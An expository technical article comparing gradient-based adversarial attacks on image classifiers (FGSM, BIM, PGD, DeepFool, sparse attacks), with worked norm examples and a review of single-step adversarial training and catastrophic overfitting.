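# FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool compared with sparse adversarial attacks

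## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how is its size measured?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a trained classifier assign it to the wrong class. Most research concerns images, where the perturbation δ is a list of numbers that an attacker adds to the pixel values x. The altered image x + δ often looks the same as the original to a person. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) recounts that spammers were disguising their messages to get past learned filters well before deep learning. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that deep image classifiers have a similar weakness, and that the changes can be too small to see.

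Later attacks differ in how many pixels they change and by how much. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) and DeepFool are dense attacks, which usually change nearly every pixel by a little. Sparse attacks change a few pixels, often by a lot. Early examples are the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) and one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Comparing the two kinds requires a measure of perturbation size. Several measures are in use, and which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the measure.

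### The classifier and the attacker

The classifier takes an image as d numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. The classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class. The margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, and the classifier is wrong when the margin is negative. If the first class in this example is the true one, the loss is about 0.41 and the margin is 1.

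An attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it. The attacker uses the input gradient, a list of d numbers (here 3,072) that give the rate at which the loss changes as each input value increases. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of them in one backward pass through the network, so a gradient takes little more computation than a prediction.

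Not every attacker can compute that gradient. Yuan and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows everything about the model, including its weights and training data. The gradient attacks compared here need only access to the gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs (a label or a set of confidence scores), like a customer of an online classification service. This attacker can query the model many times, or build the perturbation on another model and hope it fools the target model too, which it often does.

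Attackers also differ in their goals. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong class, such as making a face recognition system identify the attacker as an authorised user. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, which is easier because there are more ways to succeed. An attacker can perform an untargeted attack by running targeted attacks towards several classes and keeping the smallest perturbation, or by directly lowering the probability of the correct class. Targeted and untargeted attacks are the same when there are only two classes.

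### Four measures of size

Suppose an input has four values and the perturbation is δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, which is 0.4. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, which is 0.5. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, which is 0.7. The ℓ0 "norm" is the number of entries that changed, which is 2.

A limit on the ℓ∞ norm allows every value to change, but only by a small amount. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, motivate this limit by the precision of digital images, which often store 8 bits per value and so lose any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier has no good reason to react to changes below that precision. A limit on ℓ0 restricts how many values can change, but lets each of them change by any amount within the valid range. The ℓ1 norm also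 tends towards sparse changes but does not guarantee them. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, point to ℓ1 attacks that find non-sparse perturbations, and so use ℓ0 to enforce sparsity strictly.

ℓ0 is written in quotation marks because it breaks one of the rules for a norm. Doubling a perturbation should double its norm, but the number of changed entries stays the same. The set of perturbations within an ℓ0 limit is also not convex. For example, with a limit of one changed entry, the average of a perturbation that changes only the first entry and one that changes only the second is outside the set, because it changes both. Many standard optimisation methods rely on convex sets, which is one reason sparse attacks are difficult.

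Papers count ℓ0 in two ways, so their figures may not be directly comparable. A colour pixel has three values, one each for red, green and blue, and some papers count changed pixels while others count changed values. For example, Zhong and colleagues cite a limit of 120 pixels for training on CIFAR-10, which becomes 360 when they count values. These limits are not equivalent, because changing 120 pixels alters at most 360 values, but an attacker allowed to change any 360 values could change one in each of 360 pixels, which is over a third of the image.

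### Two problems that attacks solve

With a measure chosen, an attacker can set one of two problems. The first fixes the budget ε and looks for the most harmful perturbation within it:

maximise loss(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

The second fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest perturbation that achieves it:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to class(x + δ) ≠ class(x) and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

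The last condition in both problems is the box constraint, which keeps every pixel value valid. Attacks that try to solve the first problem are called fixed-budget attacks, and those that try to solve the second are called minimum-norm attacks. FGSM, BIM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, usually with an ℓ∞ limit. DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack that uses ℓ2 by default, and the Carlini-Wagner attack is another, with separate versions for ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0. JSMA combines the two approaches, changing pixels until the classifier outputs the target class or the number of changed pixels reaches a cap. Among later sparse attacks, SparseFool looks for a small perturbation, while Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD change at most k pixels, where k is fixed in advance.

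A fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails on each image, and the results over a test set give the model's robust accuracy, which is the share of images it classifies correctly both without and under attack. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, and these distances can be used to calculate robust accuracy at every budget. A fixed-budget attack can also give a distance for each image if it is repeated with different values of ε. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) took a similar approach to compare FGSM with its own method, using the smallest ε at which FGSM fooled the network on 90% of the images.

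### The best step for each norm

For a deep network neither problem has an exact solution that anyone can compute in reasonable time. Most attacks therefore replace the loss near x with a straight-line approximation. If g is the input gradient, then

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ,

where g·δ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The fixed-budget problem, leaving aside the box constraint, is now to make g·δ as large as possible within the budget. The answer depends on the norm.

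Under an ℓ∞ limit, each entry may move by up to ε regardless of the others. The loss therefore rises most when every entry moves the full distance, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative, which gives δ = ε·sign(g). The loss then rises by ε‖g‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

An ℓ2 limit caps the length of δ at ε but does not restrict its direction. The product g·δ is greatest when δ points in the direction of g, so the best step is the gradient rescaled to length ε, δ = εg/‖g‖₂, which gives a gain of ε‖g‖₂.

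An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the absolute changes to all entries at ε. Each unit of change to entry i raises the loss by |gᵢ|, so the largest increase, ε‖g‖∞, comes from putting the whole change into the entry with the largest absolute gradient. If several entries tie for the largest, any division of the change among them does equally well, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes. In practice, the box constraint limits how far one pixel value can move, so the ℓ1 variant of FGSM in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) takes the input values in order of gradient size and pushes each to its limit.

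*Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) sets out these three steps, which explain much of the difference between dense and sparse attacks. For the same gradient, the ℓ∞ step changes every pixel, while the ℓ1 step changes a single value. In each case the gain is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual of ℓp is ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are each other's duals and ℓ2 is its own.

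For the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 steps, *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the straight-line approximation falls short of the true maximum by an amount of order ε², so halving a small budget cuts the error to about a quarter. This result describes small ε and doesn't guarantee that the budgets used in practice are small enough. Iterative attacks exist because they often aren't.

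### A linear classifier with four inputs

The same reasoning solves the minimum-norm problem exactly when the classifier is linear. Let f(x) = w·x + b, with one class where f is positive and the other where it is negative. To reach the boundary, a perturbation has to shift f by |f(x)|. A perturbation of size ε can shift f by at most ε times the dual norm of w. The smallest sufficient size, which is also the distance from x to the boundary in the ℓp norm, is therefore

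|f(x)| / ‖w‖q.

If w = (4, −2, 1, −1), b = −0.2 and every input value is 0.5, then f = 2 − 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the classifier outputs the positive class.

For ℓ∞, the dual norm of w is 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8, and the distance is 0.8/8 = 0.1. The perturbation is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which moves all four inputs equally far, each in the direction that lowers f. For ℓ2, the dual norm is √22, or about 4.69, and the distance is about 0.171. The inputs move in proportion to their weights, by roughly (−0.145, 0.073, −0.036, 0.036). For ℓ1, the dual norm is the largest weight, 4, the distance is 0.2, and the perturbation is (−0.2, 0, 0, 0). All three perturbations bring f to exactly zero, and slightly larger ones in the same directions would change the class.

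| Perturbation | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | ℓ1 size | Inputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest in ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Smallest in ℓ2 | 0.145 | 0.171 | 0.291 | 4 |
| Smallest in ℓ1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

Each perturbation is the smallest by its own measure but larger than another by a different measure. The first and the last have the same ℓ2 length, although the first changes every input and the last changes only one. The minimum ℓ0 size is one changed input, but several perturbations achieve it. Lowering the first input by 0.2 or 0.5 would work, as would raising the second by 0.4.

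The change from dense to sparse is gradual between these cases. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) uses a lemma from earlier work by Melachrinoudis that gives the smallest perturbation for any p ≥ 1. The size of each entry is proportional to |wᵢ|^(q − 1). For ℓ∞ the exponent is 0, so all inputs change by the same amount. For ℓ2 it is 1, so each input changes in proportion to |wᵢ|. At p = 1.1 it is 10, and the first input in the example changes 1,024 times as much as the second.

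Something similar happens in deep networks, although they are not linear. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, computed perturbations for VGG-19, a large image classifier, at several values of p. The changes were concentrated on a few pixels when p was close to 1 and spread over all pixels as p grew. In their analysis, they assume that the boundary between classes is nearly flat close to a typical image, and they cite evidence that this holds for modern networks.

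They also compared adversarial perturbations with random noise. For a linear classifier with randomly chosen weights, random noise measured in any ℓp norm with p above 1 has to be larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor of the order of √d to have a fair chance of changing the class. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. This is why a network can classify a grainy photograph correctly and still fail on a much fainter, carefully chosen change. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect of dimension by noting that if the n weights have average magnitude m, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can shift the output by εmn. The four-input classifier has m = 2 and n = 4, so ε = 0.1 gives the 0.8 found above. With 3,072 inputs and the same average magnitude, an ε of about 0.00013 would produce the same shift.

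### Why budgets in different norms do not match

Converting a budget from one norm to another also depends on the number of inputs, d. If all d values change by ε, the perturbation has ℓ2 length ε√d and ℓ1 length εd. The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 scale of an 8-bit image. Changing all 3,072 values by that amount gives an ℓ2 length of about 0.0314 × 55.4 = 1.74, compared with the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

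The table compares the common CIFAR-10 budgets listed by Zhong and colleagues with two extreme perturbations, one dense and one sparse. The sparse one changes 360 values from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

| Measure | Common budget | All 3,072 values moved by 8/255 | 360 values moved by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 0.031 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | 1.74 | 19.0 |
| ℓ1 | 24 | 96.4 | 360 |
| ℓ0 (values) | 360 | 3,072 | 360 |

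Each perturbation just meets the budget in its own norm and exceeds the budgets in the other three. A robust accuracy of 50% at ε = 8/255 and one of 50% at k = 120 pixels therefore measure robustness under different constraints, so we can't rank the two attacks from those figures alone.

Some papers convert budgets anyway. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) pairs an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 for images of 224 × 224 × 3 values. The largest ℓ2 length that this ℓ∞ budget allows is about 4.6, which a perturbation reaches only if every value moves by the full 3/255. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* uses the same rule to give its ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks budgets of ε√d and εd. Budgets matched this way can still permit different shifts in f. In the four-input example with ε = 0.1, the matched budgets are 0.1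 in ℓ∞, 0.2 in ℓ2 and 0.4 in ℓ1, and the largest shifts they permit are 0.8, 0.94 and 1.6. The ℓ1 attack can therefore shift f twice as far as the ℓ∞ attack. On a linear function, this rule never lets the dense ℓ∞ attack cause a larger shift than the sparse ℓ1 attack, and their largest shifts are equal only if all the weights have the same magnitude.

### The L-BFGS attack

The first attack on deep networks used none of these one-step formulas. Szegedy and colleagues posed a targeted minimum-norm problem in ℓ2: find the image closest to x, with all its values between 0 and 1, that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the paper that introduced the Carlini-Wagner attack, restates how they made this manageable. They dropped the hard requirement on the class and minimised a weighted sum instead,

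c·‖x − x′‖₂² + loss(x′, target class),

where x′ is the altered image. The first term keeps x′ close to the original, and the second falls as the network comes to favour the target class. The minimiser was L-BFGS, a general-purpose routine that uses a record of recent gradients to estimate how the function curves. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too large, the image hardly changes and the attack fails; if it is too small, the attack succeeds with a needlessly large perturbation. A line search tries different values of c to find the one that gives the closest adversarial image, and every trial is an optimisation of its own, with many passes through the network.

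The L-BFGS attack finds small perturbations, but it is slow. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed it on a CIFAR-10 network at more than 50 seconds per image on a 2015 laptop, against 0.18 seconds for FGSM. Its perturbations averaged 2.4% of the image's ℓ2 length, against 12% for FGSM, though the comparison slightly disadvantages FGSM, which limits perturbation size in ℓ∞. The researchers considered L-BFGS too slow for large datasets and gave no figures for it on their two ImageNet networks. Its slowness was also a problem for adversarial training, a defence in which a model learns from adversarial inputs generated during training. This needs new perturbations at every step, and Goodfellow and colleagues judged it impractical while each one required this kind of optimisation.

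## How does FGSM work, and when is one step enough?

The Fast Gradient Sign Method replaces the long L-BFGS search with a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014, partly to make adversarial training computationally practical and partly to support a theory of why adversarial examples exist, though that theory has held up less well than the attack.

### One gradient, one step

FGSM produces the adversarial image

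x + ε·sign(∇J),

where J is the loss for the true class and ∇J is the input gradient. The attacker runs the image forward through the network to get the loss, then runs one backward pass to get the gradient. Each gradient entry gives way to its sign (+1, −1 or 0), and the attacker multiplies the signs by ε and adds them to the image. Clipping then moves any value outside the valid range back to the nearest limit. The whole cost is one forward and one backward pass, plus another forward pass if the attacker wants to check the result.

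The FGSM step is the best ℓ∞ step when the loss is linear, and it depends only on the signs of the gradient entries, not their sizes. If the gradient is (0.02, −3, 0, 0.5), the first, second and fourth input values all change by ε, although the loss is 150 times as sensitive to the second as to the first. The third stays the same because only values with a gradient entry of exactly zero are unchanged.

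A targeted version subtracts ε·sign(∇J) instead, where J is now the loss for the class the attacker wants. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) often targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

### Exact for logistic regression, approximate for deep networks

One FGSM step is enough for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. With f(x) = w·x + b and a label y of +1 or −1, its loss is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), which decreases as y·f(x) increases. The input gradient is w times a number whose sign depends only on y, so for a given y its signs are the same at every x and later steps can't improve on the first. FGSM lowers y·f(x) by ε‖w‖₁, the most that any perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget can achieve. Clipping to the valid input range can make this reduction smaller, but the step is still optimal because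 each coordinate of x contributes to f separately.

In the four-input example from the previous section, f is 0.8, and an FGSM step with ε = 0.1 reduces it to zero. If the positive class is correct, the loss rises by 0.32, from 0.37 to 0.69. The straight-line approximation predicts a rise of 0.25, but FGSM still finds the best perturbation because it uses only the signs of the gradient.

In a deep network, the gradient's signs can change along the step. Suppose that as one input value increases, the loss rises at a rate of 1 for the first 0.1 and then falls at a rate of 2. With ε = 0.1, FGSM raises the loss by 0.1, which is the maximum. With ε = 0.25, it steps past the peak and leaves the loss 0.2 lower than at the start. The gradient at the starting point is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to predict the overshoot.

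### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are nearly linear, whereas a common guess before 2014 was that extreme nonlinearity caused them. Deep networks would then share the weakness of the linear classifiers in the previous section, where tiny changes of size ε to n inputs with mean absolute weight m add up to a shift of εmn. Engineers choose components such as rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output either zero or their input, because nearly linear networks are easier to train.

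If this is right, a perturbation designed for a linear model should also fool deep networks, and in their experiments it did. With ε = 0.25, FGSM made a shallow softmax classifier misclassify 99.9% of MNIST's handwritten digits. A maxout network, a deeper model built from piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images at ε = 0.1.

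These budgets are large by later standards. The researchers defended 0.25 by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 ε applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it is not on the 0-to-1 scale used for the common budget of 8/255.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes a maxout network trained on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss on FGSM images, which were regenerated throughout training. Its error rate on FGSM images was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% without this training. Networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size still had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. The gain seemed to come from training on the gradient direction, but the tests used only FGSM, the attack that the network had trained on.

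### Two objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the shift εmn has to be compared with the original output w·x. If an image gains pixels while the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, both quantities grow in proportion to n, so the shift stays the same size relative to the output.

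They checked this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies n by about 51. A linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To fool it on 99% of the digits, they needed perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Divided by the square root of the number of pixels, both come to about 0.16 per pixel, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

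They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise on the left half and solid black or solid white on the right. The trained classifier ignores the noise and gives every pixel on the right equal weight. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would also see that image as halfway between the classes. Small changes therefore don't flip the predicted class, even though the model is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

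Tanay and Griffin's own account starts from the fact that real images vary in only some of the possible directions. A boundary can separate the classes well and still pass close to every image if it tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Suppose one class sits at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0). The classifiers f = x₁ and f = x₁ + 10x₂ agree on all the data, since x₂ is always zero. The ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is 1 for the first classifier and 1/11 for the second. Tanay and Griffin found that weak regularisation (little penalty on complicated solutions during training) allows this kind of tilt in linear classifiers. Their mathematics covers only the linear case, so the extension to deep networks is plausible but unproven.

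The objection does not affect the √d gap between random and adversarial perturbations described in the previous section. That gap compares two perturbations with each other, so it remains even if the output grows with the image. The objection does show that having many inputs is not enough to conclude that small perturbations suffice, because that also depends on how far f(x) is from zero relative to ‖w‖₁.

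The second objection is that deep networks may not be nearly linear around an image. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions and changes slope at their borders. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a method that finds every border along a straight line between two inputs. They applied it to lines from test images to FGSM images that the network classified differently. If the linear explanation were literally true, each line would stay inside one region. Instead, the lines crossed many regions, and usually more than lines of the same length in random directions. In one set of results for normally trained networks, the median ratio of regions crossed by the FGSM line to regions crossed by the random line was 1.36, although about a quarter of the FGSM lines crossed no more regions than the random ones.

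Crossing a border matters little if the gradient barely changes, so the study also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. They differed by more than 250% on average. By this measure, the straight-line approximation is poor at the distances where FGSM succeeds.

FGSM can still work when the gradient varies along the line, because the total change in the loss is the average, along that line, of the dot product of the local gradient and δ. That average can be large and positive even when individual gradient entries vary widely. Sotoudeh and Thakur chose lines on which the attack had already succeeded, so their data show that one step fooled the network even though it was far from linear. The attack's success is therefore weak evidence for the theory that inspired it.

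### Where one step falls short

One step comes close to the best available attack when ε is small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that the loss is then often linear enough for FGSM to produce images close to those PGD finds. PGD takes many small steps of the same kind and keeps the image within the ε budget after each one. At larger ε, the two methods produce less similar images.

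Kurakin and colleagues measured the difference with the Inception v3 network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the network's accuracy under attacks that aim for the least likely class, with ε on the 0–255 scale.

| Training | Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One step | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Standard | Iterative | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
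| On one-step examples | One step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| On one-step examples | Iterative | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The first row shows the overshoot from the one-input example. The one-step attack does slightly worse at ε = 16 than at ε = 8, whereas an attacker who solved the problem exactly could never do worse with a larger budget, since every smaller perturbation remains available. Ordinary FGSM also gains little from a larger budget, as the error rate it caused on ImageNet stayed between about 63% and 69% for every ε from 2 to 32.

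A successful FGSM attack is enough to show that a network is weak. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, an MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3. A failed FGSM attack is much weaker evidence that a network is robust, because a stronger attack may still succeed. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM but 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. They also criticised Shaham and colleagues for testing only with FGSM and reporting 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier could tell the images apart.

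One step has an advantage over several in black-box attacks that build the perturbation on another model. Kurakin and colleagues took images that fooled one Inception v3 network at ε = 16 and tried them on a second copy with different starting weights. FGSM images fooled the second network 56% of the time, BIM images 46%, and images from the iterative least-likely-class attack 13%. They suggest that iterative attacks may overfit to the network they were built on.

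### Why FGSM training can give false robustness

The lower half of the table shows a network that looks robust only when tested with the one-step attack. Training on one-step examples raised accuracy under that attack at ε = 8 from 27.2% to 74.5%, but accuracy under the iterative attack rose only from 1.8% to 3.0%.

Adversarial training is meant to lower the highest loss within the budget, but FGSM training targets only the loss at the corner given by the gradient signs. That loss can fall because the network becomes robust throughout the budget, or because its loss surface bends so that the gradient leads to a harmless corner. The second outcome is called gradient masking. In the one-input example, a network whose loss has a small peak at 0.1 and is low at 0.25 would withstand FGSM at ε = 0.25, but a shorter step would still reach the peak. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine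 Learning* (2019) cites evidence that gradient masking accounts for most of the apparent robustness from single-step training.

Kurakin and colleagues found that a network they trained on FGSM images classified those images more accurately than clean ones, at 88.7% for ε = 8 compared with 76.6%. They called this label leaking, because the network learns to infer the true label from the perturbation. FGSM uses that label to compute the gradient, and the resulting pattern of signs is simple and predictable. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks and with one-step attacks that did not use the true label. They therefore advised against testing robustness with the true-label version and suggested using the network's predicted label instead.

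Leaking may not require the true label, however. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the effect even when the attack did not receive that label. It also reports that the one-step direction lowered the loss for some small values of ε, and proposes this as the cause. On that account, label leaking is an overshoot that the network has learned to produce, and no hidden code in the perturbation is needed to explain it. The two mechanisms are compatible, and both depend on FGSM producing only one predictable perturbation per image.

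### Catastrophic overfitting

The failure can also happen suddenly, partway through training. Accuracy under PGD drops to 0% while the network still resists FGSM, which Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded 0.00% robust accuracy for FGSM training run to the end, compared with 50.48% for training with ten-step PGD.

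Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse in a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, or pass through the training data. More frequent checkpoints showed that most of the fall took about 75 batches. In one interval of 100 batches, PGD accuracy dropped from 44% to 11% while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions, which is 1 when they coincide, went from 0.82 to 0.00. By then the FGSM direction was no longer relevant, so the network was in effect training on clean images. Even a three-step PGD attack did not reveal the problem, since robust accuracy under it was 86%.

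The warning signs are easy to miss. Pan saw the two directions diverge over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. The thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes another sign, a few "abnormal" training examples on which the FGSM step lowers the loss. In its experiments, a penalty that discourages such examples prevented the collapse.

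According to Pan, training does not correct itself because the training loss barely changes as robustness collapses. He took a running average of the weights from earlier in training, which was still robust, and followed a straight path from it to the collapsed weights. Along that path, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern, and attributes the collapse to the narrow set of directions that one step can produce. This resembles the original explanation of label leaking. The two accounts could both be true, since Pan describes what happens to the weights and the backdoor account describes what the network learns from the inputs.

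### Random starts and newer remedies

Wong and colleagues made single-step adversarial training work by starting from a random point. They added random noise within the ε limit, computed the gradient there, took the FGSM step and clipped the total perturbation back to the limit. This still needed only one gradient per image. They also recommended checking PGD accuracy on a few training images and stopping training when that accuracy collapses.

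Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it gives the network more varied examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion rejected this and argued that it shortens the perturbation, which makes the straight-line approximation more accurate. A plain FGSM perturbation has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, the maximum for its budget. With a random start, some of the noise opposes the step, so many entries end up short of the limit. For a step of size ε, the typical length is about 0.82 ε√d, assuming that the noise does not affect the gradient signs. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argued that the random start mainly helps the network recover after it begins to overfit. The paper tested this by training with plain FGSM and switching to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network stayed robust without any random start, which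 shows that recovery can be sufficient but does not rule out the effect of length.

The remedy has limits under either explanation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it fails at larger ε. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that it only delayed the collapse, from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

Many variants followed. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty fast methods under the same training conditions. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results over three runs. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. N-FGSM uses stronger noise than the ordinary random start, and LIET is a 2025 method that removes label information during training.

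| Training attack or method | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% ± 0.4 | 32 minutes |
| LIET | 50.0% ± 0.2 | 43 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 minutes |

The best single-step methods now score within a point of PGD training and take well under half the time. Plain FGSM avoids a score near zero only because the benchmark keeps the version of each network with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images, so it ignores anything that happens after a collapse. Scores for FGSM with a random start vary widely, which suggests that its success still depends partly on luck.

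The success of FGSM training also depends on the starting weights. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) adapted networks that were already robust to new tasks. At ε = 8, FGSM training reached a peak robust accuracy of 56.86% under ten-step PGD, compared with 57.78% for PGD training. With FGSM training from scratch at the same ε, robust accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. With methods that adjust only a small part of the network, collapse did not appear until ε reached 16 or 24, depending on the method.

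Pan based a fix on his diagnosis. When PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best, training resets the weights to their running average. He added this reset to a single-step method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. None of the four runs with the reset collapsed, and their AutoAttack accuracy averaged 50.45%. Because there were so few runs, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53% by Pan's calculation. The reset also works only if the averaged weights are robust. It failed with plain FGSM training, where the average can lose its robustness too.

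## How do BIM and PGD improve on a single step?

The Basic Iterative Method (BIM) and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) replace FGSM's one large step with many small ones, and compute a new gradient before each. The perturbation can follow the gradient as it changes, so it is less likely to overshoot. Each step requires a forward and backward pass, so a 20-step attack takes about 20 times as much computation as FGSM.

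### BIM's update

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced BIM with the update

x₀ = x, xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α·sign(∇J(xₜ))),

where xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. Clipping returns any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value, and also keeps it between 0 and 255. If ε is 8 and a pixel value was originally 3, for example, it has to stay between 0 and 11.

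"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" set BIM's step size α to 1 on the 0–255 scale and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives 5 steps for ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. A pixel value takes ε steps of size 1 to reach the edge of its allowed range, so this rule of thumb leaves a few spare steps for changes of direction while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

A small example shows what the extra gradients are worth. Suppose the perturbation has two entries, the budget is ε = 0.3, and the loss rises by

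L = δ₁ − 5δ₁² + δ₂.

The gradient is (1 − 10δ₁, 1), which is (1, 1) at the start. FGSM therefore moves both entries by 0.3 and reaches L = 0.3 − 0.45 + 0.3 = 0.15. The first entry has gone too far, because increasing δ₁ beyond 0.1 lowers the loss. BIM with steps of 0.1 avoids this:

| Step | Gradient before the step | δ after the step | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.15 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.25 |
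| 3 | (0, 1) | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.35 |

No perturbation within the budget raises L above 0.35, since the first entry can contribute at most 0.05 and the second at most 0.3. The step size happens to suit this loss, because the first step lands exactly on the peak. With steps of 0.15, δ₁ would alternate between 0.15 and 0, and L would never exceed 0.3375.

Kurakin and colleagues also proposed a targeted variant, the iterative least-likely-class method. It subtracts α·sign(∇J) at each step, where J is the loss for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability on the original image. They chose this target because ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another. Targeting the least likely class produces more striking errors, such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane.

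On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, BIM caused more errors than FGSM for ε below 48 but did not improve with larger ε. FGSM brought accuracy close to zero only at ε = 128, where its perturbations made the images unrecognisable to people too. The least-likely-class method made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small ε.
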